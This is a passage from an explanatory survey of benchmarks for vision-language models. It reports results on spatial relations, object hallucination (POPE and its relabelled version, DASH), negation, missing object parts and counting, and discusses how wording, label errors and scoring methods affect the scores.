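| Absolute position | 11.1 | 12.6 / 12.3 | 12.2 / 11.0 | 13.1 / 15.7 | 11.7 / 11.8 |
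| Relative position | 25.0 | 28.0 / 26.6 | 30.5 / 29.7 | 25.5 / 26.7 | 30.3 / 28.8 |
| Existence | 50.0 | 58.3 / 51.2 | 55.4 / 50.1 | 57.9 / 51.9 | 50.9 / 50.0 |
| Count | 11.1 | 25.1 / 23.2 | 37.4 / 37.1 | 14.4 / 21.2 | 36.5 / 35.6 |

CLIP averaged 33.5% on image-to-text matching and 30.5% on text-to-image matching, not far above the 27% expected from guessing. It named the objects with 84–95% accuracy, depending on the subset. Peng and colleagues describe all four models' performance as close to random guessing.

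That description fits relative size very well. All eight scores are within about one point of chance, and each is based on 1,500 choices, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points if the choices are independent. The description also fits position fairly well. The best score on relative position is 5.5 points above chance, and most scores on absolute position are within two points of chance.

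It doesn't fit count. BLIP chose the right number 37.4% of the time, more than three times the chance level, and CoCa was close behind. Because the subsets have different chance levels, a fairer comparison is the share of the distance from guessing to perfection that a model covers:

(accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance)

By this measure, BLIP's image-to-text score covers 30% of the distance for count, 15% for absolute size, 11% for existence, 7% for relative position and none for relative size. Some of the count result may come from object size rather than counting, since SPEC's objects get smaller as their number goes up. But the models were clearly using some information from the pictures, which an average over the six subsets hides.

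The existence results show why it helps to score both directions. CLIP was right 58.3% of the time when choosing a caption, but only 51.2% when choosing an image. A model that ignored the word "no" would pick the picture with the giraffe for both captions and be right exactly half the time. All four models scored close to that when choosing an image.

### How much the wording matters

A generative model's score also depends on how the researcher phrases the question. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* with a benchmark named TableTest. Its computer-made pictures show pairs of everyday objects side by side on a table, such as a blender to the right of a cupcake. The 64 objects form 4,032 ordered pairs. All three models in the study could name the objects at least 96% of the time when each object appeared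 alone.

Khemlani and colleagues then used the same two-object pictures to ask about left and right in eight ways. "BLIP" here is InstructBLIP, a generative model related to the BLIP that SPEC tested.

| Task | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a statement is true or false | 86% | 95% | 50% |
| Choose a correct statement from four | 86% | 84% | 16% |
| Choose an incorrect statement from four | 44% | 43% | 38% |
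| Answer "left of or right of?" | 98% | 85% | 51% |
| Answer the same question with "inside of" added | 97% | 90% | 31% |
| Fill in both objects in "The … is to the left of the …" | 26% | 39% | 36% |
| Name the object on one side of the table | 88% | 89% | 47% |
| Fill in "left" or "right" | 74% | 84% | 52% |

Llama 3.2's scores ranged from 26% to 98% on a fact that a person sees at a glance. It would have appeared nearly perfect on a benchmark that used only the "left of or right of?" question. In the third task, two of the four statements were incorrect, so guessing would have scored 50%. All three models scored lower.

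One possible explanation is that the models didn't understand the harder instructions. To check, Khemlani and colleagues replaced each picture with two sentences saying which object was on which side. Llama 3.2 then filled in both objects correctly 96% of the time and, when asked to choose an incorrect statement, did so 85% of the time. It could follow the instructions, but it couldn't reliably combine them with what was in the picture. However, the text version is easier in one respect, because it states each object's position.

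Small changes within a task also affected accuracy. When object A was on the left, the three models together answered "Is A to the left of, or to the right of B?" correctly 89% of the time. When the question mentioned "right" before "left", accuracy fell to 66%. Khemlani and colleagues suspected that models tended to repeat whichever relation came first, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers added "inside of" to the options, so the cause remains unclear. Llama 3.2 answered well in either order. The models were also better at accepting true statements (88%) than at rejecting false ones (66%). BLIP accepted 73% of the true statements and rejected only 23% of the false ones, so its accuracy of about 50% came mostly from agreeing.

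*Vision language models are blind* (2024) found much less sensitivity when models had to read a letter with a red oval around it. Asking which letter was "being circled" or which character was "being highlighted with a red oval" made little difference. Both wordings call for the same answer in the same format, whereas TableTest mostly changed what the model had to do with the information. The TableTest evidence is also limited to three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards.

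The same prompt can produce different results. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) describes tabletop scenes with three or four blocks of different sizes, one of them hidden from a figure on the far side of the table. The experiment included the same basic prompt in every batch of questions, and the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose the hidden block differed by up to 8.1 percentage points between batches. If researchers have not repeated both of the wordings they are comparing, a gap of a few points may therefore be noise.

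### Comparing matching scores with written answers

Bugliarello and colleagues found that ALBEF, a fusion model, beat BLIP on three of four detailed benchmarks when both were trained on 14 million images, although BLIP does better on most ordinary tasks. They suggest BLIP may have done worse because it was trained to generate text, while the benchmarks used only matching scores. Written answers can also make a model look worse than it is, because it might fail to give a correct answer in the required form.

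Both problems affect attempts to measure progress on VALSE. In *Evaluating Linguistic Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs in the Lens of Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Dogan, Kesen and colleagues tested 14 generative models on VALSE. They showed each model one sentence at a time and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the sentence described the image. LLaVA-NeXT-34B, a successor to LLaVA, scored 97.0% on existence, 82.1% on counting and 57.4% on spatial relations.

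The proper comparison for LLaVA-NeXT-34B is with ViLBERT 12-in-1's judgements of single sentences, which were 89.0% correct for existence, about 67% for counting and 53.4% for spatial relations. LLaVA-NeXT-34B was better on all three, with the largest gain on counting and a very small one on spatial relations. Its score for spatial relations is lower than the 67.7% that ViLBERT 12-in-1 achieved in 2021, but the two aren't comparable because the older model was choosing between a caption and a foil.

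Some of the other scores were far below the 50% that guessing would earn. OpenFlamingo-3B got 9.0% on spatial relations because it often wrote something irrelevant instead of yes or no. When Dogan and colleagues put four similar questions with their answers in the prompt, its score rose to 52.9%. The examples had taught it the format, but it still did little better than guessing. Idefics-9B went from 53.8% on the same task with no examples to 83.6% with eight examples that included written reasoning.

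*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) compares the two ways of scoring. Generative models from 2024 beat VALSE's original models when they chose between the caption and the foil shown together, but were not generally better when they judged each sentence separately. The paper explains that seeing both sentences lets a model pick the more plausible one without relying on the image. This agrees with the text-only results on VALSE, where the wording most often revealed the correct caption for spatial relations.

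The leading generative models of 2026 appear to have no published SPEC scores, and new scores for them couldn't simply be added to the 2023 table. A matching score requires the probability that a model gives to an answer, which companies don't always release. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in September 2025 because GPT-5 did not provide those probabilities. Researchers would have to turn SPEC's captions into questions, and the results would then depend on the wording as well as on the pictures.

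## Whether an object is present

A model may give the wrong answer about whether a picture contains a giraffe for several reasons. It may miss a giraffe that is small or half hidden. It may report a giraffe that isn't there because the picture shows a savannah, an error researchers call object hallucination. Or it may correctly detect that there is no giraffe but misread the word "no" in the caption. A wrong answer on SPEC's existence captions could come from any of these errors. Other benchmarks help to separate them.

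### POPE

The best-known test of object hallucination is POPE, which uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Li, Du and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* after finding that captions gave unstable results. When they asked LLaVA for "a short caption", 10.5% of the objects it mentioned were absent from the picture, compared with 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description".

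The questions concern 500 photographs from COCO, whose annotators had marked every object belonging to 80 everyday categories. Each photograph has six questions. Three are about objects in the picture, and three are about absent objects, which Li and colleagues chose in three ways:

- **Random:** any absent categories.
- **Popular:** the absent categories that are most common in the whole dataset.
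- **Adversarial:** the absent categories that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

For a photograph of a laptop and a keyboard, the random choice might be a zebra, the popular choice a person and the adversarial choice a mouse. Each version of the test has 3,000 questions, and all three share the 1,500 questions whose answer is "yes".

The popular and adversarial versions reflect the errors that Li and colleagues had found in captions. For four models, the ten most common of COCO's 80 categories accounted for between 42% and 55% of the invented objects on average. In photographs with a dining table, the ten categories that most often appear with one accounted for 56% to 66%.

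### The bias towards "yes"

POPE's main score is F1. Suppose two models answer the six questions about one photograph, one saying "yes" too readily and the other answering cautiously.

| | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager model | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 100% | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| Cautious model | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 100% | 80% | 83% |

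The eager model finds every object, but two of its five "yes" answers are wrong. Its accuracy is 17 points lower than the cautious model's, but its F1 is only five points lower.

InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, was on the eager side:

| Version | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.9% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 55.2% |
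| Popular | 93.9% | 75.1% | 81.4% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial | 93.3% | 67.7% | 74.4% | 69.0% |

Recall hardly changes, because the questions about present objects are the same. Precision falls entirely because of the answers about absent objects. These figures imply that InstructBLIP said "yes" to about 16% of the questions about randomly chosen absent objects and 45% of those about adversarially chosen ones. LLaVA said "yes" to 99% of all questions in the adversarial set, and MultiModal-GPT said "yes" to all of them.

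Li and colleagues present POPE as less sensitive to wording than caption-based tests, since LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four versions of the question. This is weak evidence, because any model that nearly always answers "yes" will score about 67% however the question is phrased. Comparing the models' answers with their own captions gives more convincing evidence. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445, of which five appeared.

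### Errors in POPE's own labels

POPE takes its answer key from COCO's annotations, which contain mistakes. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

| POPE's answer | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
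| No, adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from look-alikes, such as a scooter marked as a motorcycle or parsley marked as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels were mostly for objects that are hard to spot, such as a person behind glass. Ambiguous cases included a teddy bear, which some annotators had counted as a bear. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous.

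Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth on average F1, although its score rose from 90.1% to 91.3%. The larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second, with 94.1%. The wrong labels had marked "yes" as correct and "no" as incorrect when, for example, the question was about a motorcycle but the image showed a scooter. This had favoured InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" more often than most models. InternVL2.5-78B appeared to miss 254 objects under the old labels but only 78 under the new ones.

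The corrected results also show that models with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. PaliGemma-3B, with an F1 score of 90.7%, missed 13% of the objects that were present and reported 3% of the absent ones as present. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, with an F1 score of 88.2%, missed 0.2% of the present objects and reported 21% of the absent ones. POPE doesn't sort objects by size, so the scores can't be used to determine how many of PaliGemma's misses were small objects.

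The test remained easy after the label corrections, which removed unfair questions but added no difficult ones. Fifteen of the 17 models scored above 90%, and less than three points separated the top ten.

Researchers were still using POPE in 2026. *Mask What Matters* (2026) adopts the corrected labels for its COCO questions. In *TGIF*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) used POPE to compare ways of reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. Their method raised the model's average F1 from 79.65% to 87.43%, while a rival method reached 87.40%. The overall improvement is large, but the 0.03-point gap between the two methods is too small to show which is better, since correcting the labels can change a model's rank by ten places.

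### Searching the web for misleading photographs

POPE covers only 80 categories and a few hundred photographs, so it can easily miss the combinations that mislead a model. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched for such combinations automatically among billions of web images. They did this for 380 kinds of object and three models, in four steps:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In a second variant, an image generator turns each description into a picture, and an optimiser adjusts the generator's input until the picture misleads the model.
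2. For each description or picture, the pipeline retrieves 20 similar web images. It keeps those where the model answers "yes" to "Can you see a … in this image?" but an object detector finds no such object.
3. It retrieves 50 images similar to each of those and filters them in the same way, to check that the error is systematic.
4. It groups similar images into clusters.

The optimiser in the first step minimises

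L = −log p_model("Yes") − log(1 − p_detector(object))

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to answer "yes". The second rises if the detector finds the object, which stops the optimiser from drawing it.

The search found more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 clusters. Some associations are easy to explain, such as a cello reported in pictures of sheet music. It is harder to explain why PaliGemma reported leopards in photographs of beads, or why a version of LLaVA-NeXT reported dams in pictures of cartoon frogs.

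Because the absence labels come from a detector, Augustin and colleagues checked ten images for each of the 380 objects by eye. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. They then checked the 137 cases in which PaliGemma had apparently hallucinated an object on POPE. The object was present in 25.5% of those and 22.6% were ambiguous, so nearly half of the apparent hallucinations were doubtful or not errors.

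DASH-B is a smaller benchmark built from this search. It has 1,341 images, covering 70 objects, that misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL into answering that an object was present. Two people confirmed that the object was absent. An equal number of images do contain the object. The table compares how often four other models correctly answered "no" on DASH-B and on POPE.

| Model | DASH-B, overall accuracy | DASH-B, absent objects | POPE, absent objects |
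|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 68.9% | 40.9% | 97.3% |
| Ovis2-8B | 71.4% | 44.8% | 94.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 75.1% | 60.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3% | 76.7% | 92.7% |

GPT-4o-mini's POPE score covers only the 77.5% of images for which it gave a valid answer. DASH-B uses images chosen because they mislead models, so its scores don't estimate how often a model reports absent objects in ordinary photographs. They show that a score of 95% on POPE doesn't rule out frequent errors on other images.

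A model can also invent fewer objects just by saying "no" more often. Augustin and colleagues tested three versions of LLaVA-NeXT that differ only in their language model. On images found for PaliGemma using the text descriptions, they reported the absent object 49%, 31% and 26% of the time. They recognised 87%, 83% and 81% of objects that were present, so the versions that invented fewer objects also missed more real ones.

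### The word "no"

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench to test whether models understand negation, which POPE and DASH-B questions do not contain. To match the caption "there is no giraffe in the image" to the right picture, a model has to detect whether each picture contains a giraffe and then choose the one without. NegBench has 79,000 examples in 18 task variations, with photographs, videos and medical images.

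In the retrieval task, a caption also mentions something absent, as in "a beach with no people", and the right picture must be among the model's top five. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four captions. For a photograph with a dog and no cat, they might be:

- This image includes a cat.
- This image does not include a dog.
- This image includes a cat but not a dog.
- This image does not include a cat.

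Only the last caption is true. A model that matches nouns and ignores "not" will prefer one of the two captions that mention the dog, both of which are false. It should do worse than guessing when the correct caption is a pure negation.

On photographs from VOC2007, a dataset with 20 kinds of object, CLIP chose the correct caption 82% of the time when that caption was affirmative but 3% of the time when it was a negation, compared with 25% by chance. Its overall score on COCO was 39%, the highest of the CLIP models in the main comparison. Larger versions of another CLIP model, with up to 632 million parameters instead of 86 million, did no better.

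Negation affected retrieval less, probably because the rest of the caption usually identifies the picture. On COCO, adding a negation lowered the top-five success rate of three CLIP models by about seven or eight points. Alhamoud and colleagues also generated 10,000 pairs of images that differ in the presence of one object. On these pairs, the drop reached 23 points for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to be more sensitive to word order.

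To look for the cause, Alhamoud and colleagues compared the text vectors of 24 affirmative and 24 negated phrasings for each object. CLIP's vectors for the two groups overlapped. ConCLIP, a version trained on negation, separated the groups but gave nearly the same vector to negated captions about different objects, so its vectors barely distinguished which object was missing.

The researchers suspected that CLIP's training captions rarely mention absent things, so they trained CLIP further on about 70 million synthetic captions, many with negations. Its multiple-choice score on COCO rose from 39.2% to 54.4%. Further training on ordinary captions from the same source instead lowered the score to 34.7%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

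A later method improved the scores much more without retraining either encoder. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, use a small text model to split a caption into what it affirms and what it denies. For "a kitchen with no toaster", they match the picture to "a kitchen" and separately measure the evidence for a toaster. If a caption contains only a denial, they reverse the evidence for the denied object:

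score("no chair") = 2c − e

Here e is the evidence that a chair is present, and c is a reference level between the typical evidence for present and absent objects. If c is 0.25, a picture with strong evidence (0.30) scores 0.20, while one with weak evidence (0.18) scores 0.32.

This method raised CLIP's multiple-choice score on COCO from 39.3% to 70.3%. When it also compared the evidence for all the objects named in the four options, the score reached 78.7%. SigLIP 2's score rose from 25.1% to 84.8%. Since the encoders did not change, the image vectors must already have contained much of the information about which objects were present. Most of CLIP's errors on this test therefore came from mishandling negation rather than failing to detect objects.

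Weak evidence for a chair can mean that the chair is small or hidden rather than absent. Pokhrel and colleagues reduce this problem by examining sections of the picture separately, but they did not measure how often it occurs. The method's accuracy fell by roughly 9–16 points when there were six or eight options instead of four. Knowing that an object is present is also not enough to judge a negation such as "a skier not looking at the camera".

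Generative models also have trouble with negation, although LLaVA-NeXT-34B did well on VALSE's simple existence sentences. For *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) used language models to negate questions from existing datasets, producing 7,379 two-choice questions. They tested 20 models from seven families, and every family struggled with the negated questions. Accuracy first fell as models got larger and then rose, so results from small models may not predict those of large ones.

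### Missing parts and false assumptions in 2026

The most recent evidence on widely used models concerns missing parts of objects. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs to remove one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They asked nine models from 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible, and asked the same question about the original photographs. The test has 452 pairs of original and edited photographs, and each request contained one image.

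| Model | Part present | Part removed | Part removed, after a detector report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 61.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 63.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 62.6% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 61.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 59.7% |
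| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 57.7% |

The models almost always recognised a part that was there, but on average they noticed that a part was missing only half the time. Three people who didn't know which photographs had been edited were right about 97.6% of the removed parts. That figure is somewhat inflated, because their answers also determined which images needed re-editing. Sonnet and Flash are also not Anthropic's and Google's largest models.

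Misreading "not visible" is unlikely to be the main cause. Luo and colleagues also asked five of the models to list every part they could see, using a prompt that didn't name the missing part. After adjusting for parts the models left out even when they were present, the results differed from those in the table by less than eight points, and the ranking was the same. The models' prior expectation that a bicycle has a handlebar is a more likely explanation.

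For the last column of the table, the researchers showed each model its first answer, told it that an object detector had not found the part, and asked it to reconsider. Every model improved, but 44% to 85% of the wrong answers remained. A real detector might still report the removed part, as OWLv2, one of three detectors in the study, did in 74% of the edited photographs.

Models can make similar errors about whole objects when something in the picture resembles them. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used 258 COCO photographs, each showing an object but not its look-alike, such as a newspaper but no magazine. The averages below cover ten models, five of which also ran in a reasoning mode.

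| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.4% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | 77.8% |
| A question that assumes an unrelated absent object is there | 72.8% |
| A question that assumes the magazine is there | 43.5% |

The last two kinds of question assume the object is present, for example by asking where it is, and a correct answer had to reject that assumption. An answer that took "magazine" to mean the newspaper counted as wrong, even though a person might sometimes reply that way to be polite.

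Reasoning had opposite effects on the two magazine questions. For the five models tested both with and without reasoning, it raised average accuracy from 79% to 81% when the question was whether the magazine was there. Accuracy fell from 61% to 40% when the question was worded as if the magazine were there. Qwen3.5-Plus, the best model on these questions without reasoning, dropped from 75% to 37% with it.

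Checking separately whether a question's premise is true appears to help. In *Grounding the Ungroundable*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) tested a system that does this on VistaQA, a benchmark where 27% of the questions ask about something absent. One model answered the question, and another checked the premise without seeing that answer. The system scored 54.7 on the benchmark's own measure, compared with 45.5 for the best published system, which used GPT-5.4. Most of the improvement came from questions with a false premise.

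## How many objects there are

To count correctly, a model has to find every object of the right kind and include each one exactly once. SPEC tests this with pictures of at most nine objects, and the best model in its 2023 results chose the right number about 37% of the time. Generative models now do much better on small numbers, so newer tests use larger numbers, or familiar objects with an unusual number of parts. The unusual objects help because a model can otherwise get the number right without counting, for example by answering "four" whenever someone asks about a dog's legs.

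### Dots and photographs

*Give the Model a Finger* compares nine models on three sets of pictures:

- PixMo-Count has photographs of 2–10 objects, with counts that people have checked.
- FSC-147 has photographs of many objects of one kind, such as apples or logs, and annotators have marked each object with a dot. The study uses photographs with 8–80 objects.
- DotArrays, which the researchers generated themselves, has 1–60 black dots on a white background. The dots are in rows, scattered at random or clustered.

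The dots all look alike, so they test counting with almost no need to recognize objects. FSC-147 combines large numbers of objects with the usual difficulties of photographs, such as objects that partly hide one another.

The models had to reply with just a number. The table shows how often that number was exactly right on the 240 pictures that all nine models were given: 90 from PixMo-Count, 100 from FSC-147 and 50 from DotArrays.

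| Model | PixMo-Count (2–10) | FSC-147 (8–80) | DotArrays (1–60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.2% | 51.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 88.9% | 52.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.4% | 24.0% | 72.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74.4% | 22.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.1% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% | 12.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.6% | 25.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
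| Grok 4.5 | 58.9% | 14.0% | 54.0% |

With so few pictures, each score has a margin of error of up to about ten points on the photographs and more on the dots. The two strongest Gemini models lead by much more than that on FSC-147, but the order of the models in the middle of the table is uncertain. The study did not include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5, so its results may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

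Large numbers of objects alone can't explain the errors on photographs. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted the dots correctly in all 50 pictures, some of which had 60 dots, but it was right 70% of the time when counting objects in photographs that had only 8–15.

Some of those errors may be disagreements about what to count. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly for 15 of the 20 photographs it was shown with 8–15 objects, yet its mean absolute error was 3.5. Its five wrong answers were off by 14 on average, so it must have reported far too many objects in at least one of them. It may have counted things that the annotators left out, or a single answer may have been very wrong. On photographs with 16–25 objects, its wrong answers were off by only about one.

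### Larger numbers

Accuracy on FSC-147 falls steeply as the number of objects rises. Each cell below is based on 20 or 40 photographs.

| Objects | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 35% |
| 16–25 | 75% | 70% | 30% | 12.5% |
| 26–40 | 40% | 47.5% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 41–60 | 45% | 32.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 61–80 | 20% | 22.5% | 5% | 2.5% |

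The wrong answers are often close. In photographs with 61–80 objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 6.2 on average and Claude Sonnet 5 by 12.3. When there are too many objects for a model to count exactly, it usually reports too few.

For the dots, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's accuracy that could fall but not rise as the number of dots increased. The model's counting range is the largest number of dots at which the curve was still at 80% or more. The two strongest Gemini models were still near or above 80% at 60 dots, so the researchers tested them on pictures with up to 200. Both had a range of 150. Claude Sonnet 5 had a range of 20, and the other six models had ranges between 3 and 7. Grok 4.20 had the lowest range, 3, with a 95% interval from 3 to 20 because the researchers tested it on only a few pictures for each number of dots.

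Some of this counting happens in reasoning that the user doesn't see. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically produced 480 hidden reasoning tokens before it gave a number, and 3,146 when there were 150 dots. GPT-5 mini's counting range fell from 7 to 2 with its reasoning turned off.

Asking for visible reasoning didn't always help. Gemini 3.7 Flash's range dropped from 150 to 80 when it had to think step by step in its answer. The researchers read its 30 replies for pictures with 80 or more dots. In six, the model tallied the dots row by row, and all six were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions and added up its estimates for each, and only eight of those replies were exact.

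A model's count may depend on irrelevant features of the picture. On a set of harder dot pictures and photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same count for a picture and its mirror image only 36% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-32B did so 68% of the time.

### Crowding and mixed objects

DotArrays also has small sets in which the dots touch, are very small, or appear among distracting dots of another colour. One set replaces the dots with circles, squares and triangles in six colours. For the weaker models, *Give the Model a Finger* reports lower scores on most of these sets than on the main one. But the main set includes many pictures with ten dots or fewer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of crowding from the effect of number. The first row below shows scores for scattered dots in similar numbers, which are a fairer reference.

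| Picture | Number to count | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered dots | 12–50 | 45% | 25% | 40% | 100% |
| Touching dots | 15–50 | 33% | 33% | 17% | 100% |
| Very small dots | 20–60 | 25% | 17% | 8% | 100% |
| Red dots among as many blue ones | 6–30 | 25% | 31% | 50% | 100% |
| Mixed shapes and colours | 8–40 | 38% | 38% | 69% | 100% |

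Each row has only 12–20 pictures, so one picture changes a score by five to eight points. Very small dots were harder for all three weaker models, although those pictures also have the highest counts. Touching dots and mixed shapes had no consistent effect. Larger studies provide better evidence that crowding matters. *Vision language models are blind* found in 2024 that models counted better when objects were further apart. Other work, cited in *Give the Model a Finger*, links errors to overlapping or hidden objects and to combinations of shapes.

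### Why the two scores disagree

Exact match and mean absolute error often rank these models differently. When counting dots, Qwen3-VL-8B was exactly right 52% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 36%. But Qwen was off by 5.0 dots on average, compared with 2.0 for Flash-Lite.

On photographs, Flash-Lite's mean error was 31.8 for 8–15 objects but 2.4 for 16–25, probably because one or more of its answers in the first group were enormous. In another test, Qwen3-VL-32B marked each dot with its coordinates before answering. This raised its exact-match accuracy from 60.7% to 68.0%, but its mean error grew from 1.6 to 17.5 because it sometimes produced long runs of coordinates that matched nothing. For rough estimates, answering without marking the dots would have been better.

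### Does pointing help?

Children count more accurately when they touch or point at each object, and *Give the Model a Finger* tests whether the same is true of models. The main conditions were:

- **List:** The model writes the coordinates of every object and a total, but never sees the points on the picture.
- **Tag:** A program draws a numbered tag at each point the model names and returns the picture. It then asks the model to check for missed objects and for objects with two tags. The model can use up to six such steps.
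- **Full toolbox:** The model can also zoom in, grey out objects it has counted and lay a coordinate grid over the picture.

The program doesn't recognise anything itself, so any improvement has to come from the model's own use of the marks.

Tagging mostly failed to improve the counts. Across nine models and three sets of pictures, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy excluded zero in six of 27 comparisons. Two of the six were gains. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 78.9% on PixMo-Count, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose from 36% to 50% on the dots. The other four were losses on the dots, including GPT-5 mini's drop from 48% to 18%. Tagging made no reliable difference to any model on FSC-147. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.2% on PixMo-Count, but this could be chance.

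Listing the points without seeing them did at least as well as tagging in 11 of 15 comparisons, so the extra step of looking at the tags added little to accuracy.

The researchers could see what went wrong by comparing the tags with the true position of each object. Gemini 3.7 Flash's typical correctly placed tag was 1.6 thousandths of the picture's shorter side from the object's centre, or about one pixel in a DotArrays picture. For GPT-5 mini the distance was about 31 pixels, more than twice the radius of a standard dot. GPT-5 mini also left 79% of the objects without a matching tag and placed 32 tags on nothing for every 100 objects, so it couldn't use its tags to keep track of what it had counted.

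The models that were better at pointing erred mainly by skipping objects. On FSC-147, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29 of every 100 objects and tagged only about two of every 100 twice. These figures somewhat overstate the model's errors, because a tag placed on a long object counts as an error if it is far from the annotator's dot.

One experiment tested whether models used the tags to get their answer or chose a number first and drew tags to fit. After a model had placed its first tags, the program secretly removed a correct one. Gemini 3.7 Flash put it back 84% of the time, Flash-Lite 57% and GPT-5 mini 33%. The final answers of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Flash-Lite also matched the number of visible tags more than 80% of the time, so the tags were part of how these two models counted.

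The order of counting affected the totals for some models, although it should make no difference. Flash-Lite reached the same total on 65% of dot pictures when it counted twice in the same order, and on 44% when it counted in opposite orders. Gemini 3.7 Flash's two totals matched about 86% of the time in both cases.

### Counting the odd ones out

A count can also depend on small visual differences. *ROSE* (Wang, He et al., 2026) uses grids of nearly identical Chinese characters, emoji or pixel-art pictures in which a few cells differ from the rest. The question doesn't describe the odd cells, so the model has to work out which picture is the usual one. Depending on the task, it then counts the odd cells in the whole grid or a given region, or "clicks" them by giving their coordinates.

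The table gives results for five of the nine models and a trained human annotator, who could zoom in. An answer counts as correct only if the number or the full set of cells is exactly right.

| | Count in whole grid | Count in region | Click in region |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.8% | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.8% | 93.9% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.3% | 65.3% | 39.5% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 64.2% | 56.9% | 20.6% |
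| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.0% | 21.2% | 9.8% |
| Human | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% |

GPT-5.5 came within about six points of the annotator on both counting tasks, with reasoning turned off where the provider allowed it. Claude Opus 4.8's result is harder to interpret because only 62.7% of its answers across all the tasks followed the required format, and an answer in the wrong format counted as wrong even if its number was right.

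Wang and colleagues then asked two models to count and to click in the same regions. GPT-5.5 counted correctly 96.7% of the time, and in 95.8% of those cases it also clicked the right cells. Qwen3.6-Plus counted correctly 63.2% of the time but clicked the right cells in only 52.7% of those cases. When a region contained no odd cells, Qwen often replied "zero" and then clicked cells anyway.

Even so, Qwen's correct counts weren't necessarily guesses. When it had to click every odd cell in the whole grid, it succeeded 67.1% of the time, so it could often find the cells and give their coordinates. Much of its difficulty came from applying the limits of the region to its clicks.

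### When the usual number is wrong

General knowledge is little help in the tests described so far, because there is no usual number of apples in a photograph or dots on a page. But a dog usually has four legs, so a model that answers "four" will nearly always be right, whether or not it uses the image. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar things so that the usual answer would be wrong. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals and to change logos on shoes and cars, and they used code to draw altered flags, boards and grids.

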